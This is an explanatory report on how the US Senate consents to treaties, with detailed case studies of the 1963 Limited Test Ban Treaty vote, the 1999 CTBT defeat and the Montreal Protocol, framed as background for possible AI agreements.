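# United States Senate Ratification of Test Ban, Ozone and Climate Treaties, and What It Implies for AI Agreements

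## How does the United States join a treaty, and who can stop it?

The United States Constitution lets the president make treaties only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Senate votes on agreements about large-scale hazards have varied widely. In 1963 the Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT), which allows nuclear tests only underground, by 80 votes to 19. In 1988 it approved the Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, by 83 to 0. In 1997 it voted 95–0 for a resolution setting conditions on any climate agreement negotiated at Kyoto. In 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would also need two-thirds consent if a president put it in the form of a treaty.

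The Senate's approval of a treaty is called *advice and consent*. *Ratification* is the president's later act of binding the country to the treaty. The Senate has no power to ratify, though people often say that it "ratified" a treaty. In an interview on the U.S. Senate website, Arthur Rynearson calls the Senate's action necessary but not sufficient, since the president may still decline to ratify. A *veto point* is a stage or office at which one actor, or a minority, can stop an agreement. A treaty faces many veto points before ratification, and at most of them it is usually stopped by inaction.

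### What counts as a treaty

In international law a treaty is any binding agreement between states, but American law uses the word more narrowly. An *Article II treaty* is an agreement that the president makes with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, under the treaty clause in Article II of the Constitution. A *congressional-executive agreement* is one that a simple majority of both houses of Congress authorises or approves. A *sole executive agreement* is one that the president makes on presidential authority alone.

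Article II treaties are a small minority of U.S. international agreements. From 1939 to 1989, the United States entered into 702 of them and 11,698 executive agreements of all kinds, according to State Department figures cited in the ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's blog. Arms control has been the main exception among political and military agreements. Legislation required arms control agreements to be treaties or to have statutory authority, and the Senate insisted on treaty form for most of them, according to *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a Congressional Research Service study prepared for the Senate.

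### From the negotiating table to the committee

The president chooses the negotiators, instructs them and decides whether to sign the treaty they negotiate. The drafters of the Constitution probably expected the Senate, which then had 26 members, to advise during talks. Presidents gave up that practice within several years, and the Senate now normally sees a treaty after its terms are settled. Congress can press for negotiations, and senators have attended arms control and environmental talks as observers, but Congress cannot make a president open talks or sign, so the president is the first who can stop a treaty.

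Signing a treaty does not yet bind the country. The Secretary of State sends the president the text with a detailed analysis, and the president transmits both to the Senate. The president controls the timing and can decide never to send a treaty he or she dislikes, often one that a predecessor signed. Once the Senate has the treaty, the president cannot take it back without the Senate's agreement, but publicly refusing to ratify it has much the same effect. The Eisenhower administration announced in the 1950s that the United States would not join a group of human rights agreements, some of which the Kennedy and Nixon administrations later revived.

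When a treaty reaches the Senate, the majority leader asks for unanimous consent to lift the secrecy an old rule imposes on it and to refer it to committee. A single senator can object, as Mike Gravel of Alaska did in 1980 over a tax convention with Israel. An objection only delays the treaty, because the full Senate can lift the secrecy by resolution.

The Foreign Relations Committee is a much more serious obstacle. It has had sole jurisdiction over treaties since 1816. Its chair, in consultation with the senior minority-party member, ordinarily decides whether to hold a hearing and when the committee will vote. The committee can report a treaty favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or it can decline to act. A bill expires at the end of each two-year Congress, but a treaty stays with the committee until the Senate disposes of it. The Genocide Convention, for example, reached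 the committee in 1949 and received the Senate's consent in 1986. The committee was not the only obstacle, since it had reported the convention favourably five times by then.

A chair can hold up a treaty only as long as most senators allow it. The Senate can take a treaty away from the committee, which is called discharging the committee, and it did so with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 before consenting to it. A motion to discharge takes a simple majority, since only the final vote and a motion to postpone indefinitely require two-thirds, according to GPO's *Treaties*, a chapter of the Senate's manual of precedents. Other committees have no formal say, but they can hurt a treaty's chances. The Armed Services Committee, for example, prepared an extensive report against SALT II, a 1979 treaty with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons.

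In August 2026 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's online list, *Treaties*, showed only one treaty document for the Congress that began in January 2025, an agreement with the United Arab Emirates on legal assistance in criminal matters. The last action on it was on 14 January 2025, six days before the change of president. This suggests that most of the blocking was happening at the first veto points, negotiation and transmittal, before treaties reached the Senate.

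### On the Senate floor

A treaty that leaves the committee goes on the Executive Calendar, the Senate's list of treaties and nominations awaiting action, and must stay there for one day. The majority leader can then bring it up by unanimous consent or by a motion that senators cannot debate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). No rule requires the leader to do so. If the Congress ends before the Senate acts, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again.

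The Senate never voted on SALT II. President Carter signed the treaty in June 1979 and the committee reported it that November, but the Senate postponed action indefinitely after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It returned the treaty to the president in October 2000.

Treaties without enough support usually never come to a vote. Roll calls therefore leave out most of the treaties that senators would have voted down, so a long run of lopsided approvals is weak evidence that two-thirds is easy to reach. The 1999 defeat of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was unusual partly because the Senate held a vote.

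Senators can prolong debate on a treaty, and ending it over their objection requires *cloture*, a vote of three-fifths of all senators in office (60 when no seat is vacant), which limits further consideration to 30 hours. In September 1992, with adjournment close and Senate leaders fearing a filibuster, the Senate invoked cloture on START I, another strategic arms treaty, by 87 to 6. Cloture usually takes fewer votes than consent, which requires 67 when all 100 senators vote. But when only 83 vote, as on the Montreal Protocol, 56 votes are enough for consent, while cloture still takes 60. For a treaty with broad support, a filibuster mainly takes up floor time, which a majority leader may not want to give up.

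### Conditions on consent

Strictly speaking, the Senate does not vote on the treaty. It votes on a *resolution of ratification*, the text by which it gives its consent, and this text can carry conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) sorts them by legal effect:

- A *reservation* changes the obligations that the United States accepts without changing the treaty's wording. The Senate once reserved a right to use incendiary weapons where they would reduce civilian casualties, in consenting to a treaty that restricts them.
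- An *understanding* interprets a term, for example by specifying that "armed conflict" does not include riots.
- A *declaration* states the Senate's opinion or policy on a matter that the treaty raises.
- Other conditions, which the Senate often labels *provisos*, usually bind the president at home, for instance to certify something or to report to Congress.

The president must accept the Senate's conditions or decline to ratify. If the Senate amends the treaty's text, the president has to reopen negotiations with every other party. For a large multilateral treaty, that comes close to rejection.

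Each condition needs only a simple majority, even though the resolution as a whole needs two-thirds. So a majority that dislikes a treaty can attach terms that the president or other governments will refuse. The same majority can also send the resolution back to committee or replace it with one that withholds consent. The Congressional Research Service study cites a 1979 list of 38 treaties that the Senate approved with reservations and that never entered into force because of them. More often, though, presidents have accepted the Senate's conditions and gone ahead. A committee chair who expects trouble may also propose conditions to win over doubtful senators.

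Some multilateral treaties forbid reservations, including the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, under which the Kyoto Protocol was negotiated. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee has repeatedly objected to these bans because it believes they prevent the Senate from exercising its constitutional role.

### After the vote

The Senate can still approve a treaty that first falls short of two-thirds. In June 1978 it voted 49 to 32 in favor of a tax convention with the United Kingdom, too few to approve it, then agreed to reconsider and approved it four days later by 82 to 5. A defeated treaty eventually returns to the committee unless the Senate resolves to send it back to the president. The CTBT stayed formally before the Senate in this way after its defeat in 1999.

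Even if the Senate consents, the president has no legal duty to ratify the treaty. To ratify, the president signs an instrument of ratification, which the United States then exchanges with the other party or, for a multilateral treaty, deposits at an agreed place. A multilateral treaty typically enters into force once a set number of countries have deposited their instruments, so other governments can also block it if too few of them ratify.

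Many treaties also need *implementing legislation*, a statute that gives their obligations effect in domestic law. A treaty cannot by itself appropriate money or create a federal crime. Both need a law that passes the House and the Senate and goes to the president, so the House can hold up a treaty even though it has no vote on it. Presidents often wait for the statute before they ratify. For example, the Senate consented to a United Nations convention on foreign arbitral awards in 1968, but the implementing law was not enacted until July 1970, and the United States ratified the convention that September. If a treaty needs continuing funds, the House can block them at each appropriation.

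### The arithmetic of two-thirds

The Constitution refers to senators "present", but in practice the Senate counts only those who vote yes or no. Approving a treaty takes two-thirds of those votes, rounded up. If all 100 senators vote, 67 are needed to approve and 34 can block. With 99 voting, the numbers are 66 and 34; with 96, they are 64 and 33; and with 83, they are 56 and 28.

Accounts of the 1999 vote differ slightly on how many votes the treaty needed. Salon's *Nuclear spanking* (1999) gives 67, which is correct for a full Senate. But the official record, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, shows that Senator Robert Byrd answered "Present" when the clerk called his name, leaving 99 votes and a threshold of 66.

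Under the two-thirds rule, a treaty passes when the yes votes are at least double the no votes. Senators who agree to miss a vote together follow the same ratio, with two supporters paired with one opponent. The Treaty of Versailles won a majority in March 1920, with 49 senators for it and 35 against, but failed because it needed 56 votes. If all 100 senators are ranked from most to least favourable, the 67th is the *pivotal senator*, whose vote completes the two-thirds. That senator will usually belong to the party opposed to the president, or to its more sceptical wing.

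The table compares the four votes with a more recent vote on the Kigali Amendment. The amendment extends the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which are refrigerant gases that warm the climate.

| Subject | Date | President's party | Senate majority | Yes–no | Votes needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 24 September 1963 | Democratic | Democratic | 80–19 | 66 | +14 |
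| Montreal Protocol | 14 March 1988 | Republican | Democratic | 83–0 | 56 | +27 |
| Conditions for a Kyoto agreement (non-binding resolution, NOT a treaty vote) | 25 July 1997 | Democratic | Republican | 95–0 | 48 (simple majority) | Not comparable |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 13 October 1999 | Democratic | Republican | 48–51 | 66 | −18 |
| Kigali Amendment | 21 September 2022 | Democratic | Democratic | 69–27 | 64 | +5 |

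The first four vote counts come from Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls (Senate vote 133 of the 88th Congress, vote 467 of the 100th, vote 205 of the 105th and vote 325 of the 106th). The Kigali count comes from ProPublica's *Senate Vote 343*. The party majorities come from Brookings' *Political Parties of Senators and Representatives* (2019), figures from the Congressional Research Service and, for 2022, Brookings' *Majority Party Chairmanships of Senate Committees and Subcommittees* (2024).

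The 1997 row records a vote on a *sense-of-the-Senate resolution*, a non-binding statement of opinion that passes by simple majority. The Kyoto conference did not meet until December, so the 95 senators had no treaty to consent to or reject.

Party strength accounts for some of the pattern. In 2022 all 48 Democrats and independents who voted supported the Kigali Amendment, which left it 16 votes short of two-thirds. It passed because 21 Republicans also voted yes, while 27 voted no. Of the presidents in the table, only Kennedy, in 1963, had a party large enough to supply two-thirds alone. Brookings counts 67 Democrats in that Senate, exactly the number needed if all 100 senators voted, so he would have needed a Republican vote to replace each Democrat he lost.

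## Why did the 1963 test ban treaty pass by 80 to 19?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and allows underground ones only if the fallout stays within the testing country's borders. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and President Kennedy sent it to the Senate three days later. In *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) told senators that it prohibited "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police". That narrow scope explains much of the vote, but not all of it. Less than a month before the signing, the heads of the American armed services had each opposed even this limited ban.

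### Why the treaty left out underground tests

The three governments set out in 1958 to ban every test. That summer, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring network could detect. They concluded that 170 control posts would pick up atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Underground tests were the problem because seismographs could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, and a country might hide a small test entirely by setting it off in a large cavern.

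American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s they usually asked for 20 inspections a year. The Soviet Union usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three again in December 1962. By then the Americans would have settled for eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, regarded inspection as spying. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

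The American demand rested partly on a mistake. After a series of underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts reported that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and Burr and Montford note that because of secrecy, no one found the error for several years.

The Senate also limited what Kennedy could accept, long before it had a treaty to vote on. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Goodby, who worked on the test ban at that agency, recalls that Kennedy believed the Senate would never approve a full ban with two or three inspections after American negotiators had asked for 20. Goodby thinks Kennedy was right.

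A ban limited to the air, space and water avoided the problem of inspections, since each side could watch for violations from outside the other's territory. The Americans and British had proposed drafts of this limited ban and a full ban in August 1962, but the Soviet Union rejected both. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept the limited version. When the Moscow talks opened on 15 July, he ruled out even a single inspection, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. The negotiators finished the limited treaty ten days later.

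The treaty also dealt with fallout, the part of testing that most alarmed the public. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, exploded with almost twice the expected force and spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat, contributing to the death of one of the crew. In the following years people learned that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, was getting into milk and other food. A study by American health agencies in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Testing was also speeding up, and the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962.

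### The Joint Chiefs name their terms

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, had changed their position several times. They supported a full ban in 1961 and a limited one in August 1962. But in April 1963 they argued that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons only by testing "in all environments". Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later said they had supported a ban earlier because they thought it was a diplomatic pose, unlikely to become a treaty.

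On 9 July 1963, six days before the Moscow talks, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported that each of the chiefs thought a limited ban was against the national interest. Kennedy did not mind the chiefs telling Congress this after he had made his own case. He feared that they would meet and adopt a joint position against the treaty, and that this position would leak during the negotiations. "God we would be in a terrible shape," he said on a tape described in *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording* (2007).

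After the treaty was negotiated, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara went through it point by point with the chiefs, for hours a day over several days. He argued that unlimited testing was letting the Soviet Union catch up. The chiefs came to support the treaty, but they wanted *safeguards*, which are domestic commitments, such as continued weapons work, that a president makes to win consent to an arms control treaty. Taylor presented four to the Senate in August. The government would run a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests and maintain modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists. It would also stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly and improve its ability to detect violations. Taylor testified that, with these safeguards, the treaty's military disadvantages were "not so serious as to render it unacceptable".

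The journalist I. F. Stone printed the safeguards in full in The New York Review of Books in May 1970 and compared them to a treaty between two powers that distrusted each other. The chiefs wanted to be able to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or if the tests were "essential to our national security". Stone read the second condition as a promise to break the treaty even if the Soviet Union was keeping it. That reading goes too far, because the treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice when extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests. The United States could therefore have resumed testing legally in at least some such cases.

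### The hearings and the case against

The Foreign Relations Committee held hearings from 12 to 27 August, and members of the Armed Services Committee and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took part. McNamara argued that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong the American lead, because underground tests were slower and more expensive and the United States had more experience with them. All but one of the witnesses believed that the United States was ahead, according to a speech in the debate preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963).

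The treaty's best-known scientific opponent was the physicist Edward Teller, who had led work on the hydrogen bomb and directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore. He thought the treaty would favour the Soviet Union, and John Foster, who then headed Livermore, shared his concerns. Norris Bradbury, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, and Harold Brown, the Defense Department's chief scientist, supported the treaty.

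Much of the technical dispute appears in the Congressional Record (1963) for 24 September, where Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri answered 36 questions from Strom Thurmond of South Carolina, an opponent. Four of the worries stand out:

- *Very large bombs.* The Soviet Union had tested much bigger weapons than the United States and might keep that lead for good. Symington replied that the United States could build a bomb of 50 to 60 megatons without further tests, and that several smaller weapons usually did the job better. He could also quote Teller, who did not place "very great importance" on the Soviet lead in this field.
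- *Missile defence.* Opponents feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in shooting down missiles and that the treaty would keep the United States from catching up. According to Symington, the hard problems were reacting fast enough and telling warheads from decoys, and neither needed nuclear tests.
- *Radar blackout.* A nuclear explosion at high altitude can blind the radar that guides a defence. Thurmond believed that the Soviet Union had learned more about this from its 1961–62 tests. Brown had testified that each side had comparable data, and neither could test further under the treaty.
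- *The survival of American missiles.* The United States planned to strike second, so it needed to know whether its missiles and communications would still work after a nuclear attack. Symington regretted that it had not settled more of these questions before the ban. He relied on the number and variety of American weapons, which made it unlikely that one or two hidden weaknesses would be decisive.

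Symington's last answer is the weakest, because he conceded gaps in what the United States knew and argued only that they would not matter much. As the Senate debate began, six of the seven members of the Armed Services Committee's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee issued a report warning of "serious, and perhaps formidable, military and technical disadvantages", as quoted in Time's *The Congress*. Symington, who sat on the subcommittee, accepted the report's facts but found its conclusions too pessimistic.

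### Kennedy's eight assurances

Everett Dirksen of Illinois, the Senate Republican leader, was at first sceptical of the treaty. The Joint Chiefs persuaded him to support it, according to *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025), a Fascinating Politics blog post that draws on the *CQ Almanac* for 1963. Dirksen also argued that rejecting the treaty would help Soviet propagandists portray Americans as warmongers.

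On Monday 9 September, as the debate opened, Dirksen and the Democratic leader, Mike Mansfield, called on the president and suggested that he put his position in writing for the doubters. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, dated 10 September, gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances", each of which met a particular worry:

1. *The government would pursue underground testing "vigorously and diligently".* Critics expected American weapons development to stall while the Soviet Union caught up.
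2. *The country would stay ready to test in the air, in space and under water, and would resume at once if the Soviet Union broke the treaty.* In September 1961 the Soviet Union had suddenly ended an informal pause in testing, and the United States had not resumed atmospheric tests until the following spring.
3. *The government would expand and improve its means of detecting violations.* This was for senators who feared secret Soviet tests.
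4. *The treaty did not limit the use of nuclear weapons in war.* Former President Eisenhower had asked for this to be made clear, because some people thought that a ban on explosions might cover wartime use.
5. *The United States would act if anyone used Cuba to get round the treaty.* Soviet forces were still on the island a year after the missile crisis, and Senator Barry Goldwater of Arizona wanted them out before the treaty took effect.
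6. *The treaty did not amount to recognition of East Germany.* The United States did not regard East Germany as a state, and some feared that its signature on the same treaty would give it that standing.
7. *The weapons laboratories would stay strong, and American forces would remain able to destroy an aggressor even after a surprise attack.* The worry here was that scientists would drift away and that Congress would relax.
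8. *Work on peaceful nuclear explosives would continue underground, and the government would seek agreement to use them in the atmosphere if they proved useful.* The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, also hoped to put nuclear explosions to civilian use, and the treaty restricted those as well.

The first, second, third and seventh of these assurances repeat the Joint Chiefs' safeguards in substance. Kennedy was more careful than the chiefs about atmospheric tests, since he tied their resumption to a breach or abrogation of the treaty. The fourth, fifth and sixth assurances mostly answered fears about what the treaty might imply, and he conceded very little by giving them.

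Kennedy made these promises in a letter to senators, and the Senate did not write them into its resolution as reservations, so the Soviet Union had no say in them. He could therefore reassure doubters without reopening the negotiations. In 1999 President Clinton's supporters relied on similar safeguards for the CTBT, without success.

The letter probably did more to enlarge the majority than to create it, though it is hard to say how many votes it changed. The Press (1963), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that week that before Kennedy released the letter, Dirksen had already announced he would vote for the treaty, and he and Mansfield were predicting a two-thirds majority. Dirksen expected the letter to be "extremely helpful" in calming other senators.

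### The public campaign

In the summer of 1963, Kennedy told aides that getting the treaty through the Senate would be "almost in the nature of a miracle", according to *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, a Cambridge thesis on the campaign for ratification. He made a televised appeal on 26 July, the day after the Moscow talks ended, and then turned to private groups for help.

The main organiser was Norman Cousins, a writer and co-chair of SANE, which campaigned against nuclear testing. In November 1962 he talked with Kennedy about a visit to Khrushchev, according to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*. The Council on Foreign Relations says that a letter from Cousins also helped persuade Kennedy to give the conciliatory speech at American University in June 1963 that improved the climate for the Moscow talks. On 7 August Kennedy met leaders of the organisations that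 Cousins had brought together as a Citizens Committee. He told them that they were taking on a very tough job and had his total support.

Most of the evidence suggests that the public favoured the treaty. A Gallup poll from the period, cited without a date by Fascinating Politics, found 63 per cent in favour and 17 per cent against. Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, who voted against the treaty, told the Senate on 24 September that both the Gallup and the Harris polls showed an overwhelming majority for it. Waging Nonviolence (2013), a news site about protest movements, however, states that 80 per cent of the public opposed the treaty in August and that the campaign reversed this, which fits badly with the other evidence.

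The 80 per cent figure may come from confusing polls with letters. Smith received more mail about the treaty than about anything else in her time in Congress, and letters against it outnumbered letters for it by more than eight to one. Letters from Maine favoured the treaty by more than three to one until Labor Day (2 September) and then turned against it. She suspected that summer visitors had written many of the earlier ones. Many senators and their aides thought that organised groups were behind the late surge of hostile mail and took little notice of it. Smith disagreed about her own mail, most of which was handwritten and in the writers' own words. She thought it was mostly hostile because opponents felt more strongly than supporters and were more willing to write.

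There is good evidence that most Americans supported the treaty by September, but little evidence that the Citizens Committee caused that support. Fallout had worried people for almost a decade, and both parties had endorsed a test ban in their 1960 platforms. The committee's campaign may have mattered more by showing senators that support existed when their mail suggested the opposite.

### The votes of 23 and 24 September

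Few senators attended the debate. Eight were present when it opened, and only three heard Goldwater speak. The treaty's opponents did not filibuster, and they joined a unanimous consent agreement, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Executive Calendar* (1963), that from 23 September limited debate on each proposed change to one hour.

They used that day to propose conditions. John Tower, a Texas Republican, wanted to delay the treaty until its original parties had added an adequate system of on-site inspection. Khrushchev had refused to allow a single inspection, so this condition would have killed the treaty. Tower also proposed to make ratification depend on the Soviet Union paying its arrears for United Nations peace and security operations. The Senate rejected the first proposal by 16 to 76 and the second by 11 to 82, according to Voteview. Goldwater's demand for a Soviet withdrawal from Cuba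 failed by 17 to 75, according to the University Daily Kansan's *Goldwater Ties A-Treaty to Cuba Policy* (1963). He had already admitted in debate that he would vote against the treaty even if the Soviet forces left.

Tower and Russell Long, a Louisiana Democrat, came closer with a proposed understanding that the treaty did not bar the use of nuclear weapons in war. Kennedy had said as much in his fourth assurance, but critics regarded the proposal as a reservation under another name. Mansfield moved to set it aside and won by 61 to 33, with a narrow majority of Republicans against him. At least 14 of those 33 must have voted for the treaty the next day, because only 19 senators opposed it. If all 33 had opposed it, the treaty would have been one vote from defeat, since 34 votes were enough to block it. The safeguards and the letter had to satisfy these senators.

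The final roll call on 24 September, as the Congressional Record gives it, divides by party and region like this:

| Senators | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats from the 11 former Confederate states | 12 | 9 |
| Other Democrats | 43 | 2 |
| Republicans from the former Confederate states | 0 | 1 |
| Other Republicans | 25 | 7 |
| Total | 80 | 19 |

Ten of the nineteen senators who voted against the treaty were from the South, including Richard Russell of Georgia, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and John Stennis of Mississippi, who chaired the Preparedness Subcommittee. Senators from outside the South voted 68 to 9 in favor.

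Kennedy needed 66 votes and his own party gave him 55, so he needed at least 11 Republicans and got 25. The change of mind by Dirksen, the Republican leader, mattered because the treaty would have failed with 65 votes if 15 of those Republicans had followed Goldwater instead.

### What did consent cost?

Stone made the harshest case against the bargain. He thought the safeguards "proved more significant than the treaty itself", because they committed the government to an intense programme of underground tests, which it used to develop new warheads, including the kind that let one missile attack several targets. George McGovern, a Democratic senator who voted for the treaty, had complained during the debate that a casual observer might think its purpose was to speed up the arms race. When Senator George Aiken asked McNamara whether the treaty would at least steady the military budget, McNamara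 said it would have no effect. The Air Force chief, General Curtis LeMay, thought the budget would probably go up.

Stone concluded that American testing had more than doubled since the treaty, because the Atomic Energy Commission told him in April 1970 that the United States had carried out 98 tests before it and 210 after. The comparison does not hold, because the commission's totals for the years before 1963, 98 American tests and 126 Soviet ones, are much too low. Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers from 1953 to 1958 alone, and more than 200 American and Soviet tests in 1961 and 1962. The 210 later tests still count against the treaty, since they mean that the United States announced more than 30 tests a year after signing it. Burr and Montford, who are more favourable to the treaty than Stone was, agree that it helped the superpowers to develop weapons by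 making underground tests routine.

Kimball and Boese write that Kennedy won the chiefs' support by promising aggressive underground testing and more money for the laboratories. Yet a good part of the arms race after 1963 would have happened without these safeguards. The treaty already allowed underground tests, which the United States was carrying out while the Senate debated, and the administration had decided in 1961 on the build-up to about 1,700 missiles that Stone deplored. The safeguards added a public commitment, backed by laboratories and budgets, which any later president who wanted to stop testing would have to undo.

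The treaty's defenders can point first to its effect on fallout. The three original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere, and Kimball and Boese judge that the treaty achieved its main purpose. France and China refused to sign and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980, respectively. Once fallout no longer threatened milk supplies, public pressure for a full ban faded, and governments did not complete one until 1996.

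They also argue that Kennedy had no full ban to give up. In July 1963 this was clearly true, since Khrushchev had refused any inspection and the Joint Chiefs opposed any treaty that banned all testing. It is less certain for the previous winter, when the two sides were only a few inspections apart and the Americans relied on faulty earthquake estimates. Even then, Kennedy would have needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty with perhaps three to six inspections a year. If 15 Republicans could have defeated the limited treaty, a full ban that the chiefs opposed would very likely have failed. In that sense the Senate's consent did depend on leaving most of the arms race alone, though mainly because of the treaty's scope and only partly because of the safeguards.

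### Kennedy, the public or a modest treaty?

Goodby gives Kennedy most of the credit and thinks there would have been no treaty in 1963 without his personal intervention. Goodby is not a neutral judge, because he also credits his own agency, along with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. His evidence is mostly about the negotiations and less about the Senate. Kennedy did keep the talks alive when many of his advisers preferred other priorities.

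The strongest argument that Kennedy's leadership explains the Senate vote is that he created the public support he needed. Eastwood (2019), in *Selling the nuclear state*, argues that Kennedy moved Americans from supporting a pause in testing to supporting its resumption, and then to supporting the treaty. If so, public opinion in 1963 was partly Kennedy's own work and cannot count as a separate cause. Burr and Montford give more weight to earlier years of activism and treat the White House campaign as the final contribution. The polls cited in these accounts are too few to settle the matter, and they do not show how opinion changed between June and September.

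Kennedy had good reason to worry about the vote in early July, when the chiefs were against a limited ban. Other observers thought the result needed little explaining, but they said so in late September, after the chiefs had testified and Dirksen had declared his support. Time said the outcome "was never in serious doubt", and Smith called it a foregone conclusion from the start. She also argued that the treaty would change very little, because Kennedy had already stopped atmospheric tests and would resume them only if the Soviet Union did.

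The chiefs' change of position is the best evidence of why the treaty passed. They opposed a ban in July and accepted one of the same scope in August, so a modest treaty was not enough by itself to win them over. By August, the agreement had been signed, the president was committed to it, and the chiefs had obtained the safeguards. Their support then helped persuade Dirksen, who brought Republican votes that Kennedy needed. Public support made the treaty safer to vote for, but it did not win over the chairmen of the Armed Services Committee and its Preparedness Subcommittee, or nearly half of the Southern senators.

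## Why did no senator vote against the Montreal Protocol?

Most disputes over the Montreal Protocol were settled before it reached the Senate. By 14 March 1988, when senators approved it by 83 to 0, American companies expected cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals whether or not the United States joined. The largest producer had come to prefer a worldwide limit to one that applied only in the United States. The hardest dispute had taken place inside the Reagan administration nine months earlier.

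Seventeen senators did not vote, so the count does not prove that all 100 supported the Protocol. If all 17 had voted no, it would still have passed with 16 more votes than it needed. The Senate approved another environmental treaty unanimously in November 1987, voting 93 to 0 for a ban on dumping ships' rubbish near the shore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

### What the Protocol required

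The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and harms crops and marine life. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) drift up into the layer and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In the 1980s manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and solvents. Halons, used in fire extinguishers, release bromine, which also destroys ozone.

Sofaer and Negroponte (1987), in *Transmittal to the Senate of the Montreal Protocol*, set out the Protocol's terms on behalf of the State Department. Each country would freeze its consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 per cent by 1994 and by 50 per cent by 1999. It would freeze its consumption of three halons three years after the Protocol took effect, with no cut scheduled. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay compliance by ten years. From 1990 the parties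 would review the evidence at least every four years, and they could then tighten the cuts without negotiating a new treaty.

### The law already on the books

A decade earlier, in 1977, Congress had added an ozone section to the Clean Air Act, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in non-essential aerosol sprays. Section 157 of the act required the head of the EPA to propose regulations for any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere in a way that could endanger public health or welfare. The EPA therefore did not have to prove that CFCs had already thinned the ozone layer.

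The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA over this duty. Under a court-approved settlement, the agency had to publish a proposed decision on further CFC rules by May 1987 and a final one that November. The deadlines later moved to December 1987 and August 1988. Benedick (1987), the chief American negotiator, said in his briefing *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* that bills in both houses of Congress would have imposed American reductions of up to 95 per cent regardless of what other countries did.

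A senator who disliked regulation could not expect to prevent it by voting against the Protocol. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, American companies would probably have faced cuts at home that their foreign competitors did not have to make. Secretary of State George Shultz called such unilateral controls "the worst possible outcome" for American industry and consumers. Rejecting the test ban in 1963, by contrast, would have left the United States free to go on testing in the atmosphere.

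Shultz and Benedick had reason to stress this danger because they wanted a treaty. But the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet body that also included the treaty's critics, gave President Reagan much the same warning. It told him in a memorandum that Congress and the courts might require American reductions, which would hurt American businesses abroad and would not be enough to protect the ozone layer.

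Section 157 also gave the EPA enough authority to carry out the Protocol, including its trade rules. Reagan did not need implementing legislation, so the House had no chance to hold the Protocol up. In December 1987 the EPA published proposed rules for a 50 per cent cut in stages, according to the Climate Institute's *U.S. Follows Mexico, Ratifies Ozone Treaty* (1988). Public comment closed five weeks before the Senate voted.

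### Why DuPont came to support controls

DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, with more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. It fought the first proposals to restrict them, but promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. In 1980 it helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users, to resist further EPA rules.

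The company learned from the aerosol ban how much it would lose if the United States regulated CFCs and other countries did not. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the global market because of the ban, while European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays. The ban also left American factories with spare capacity, and CFC prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade.

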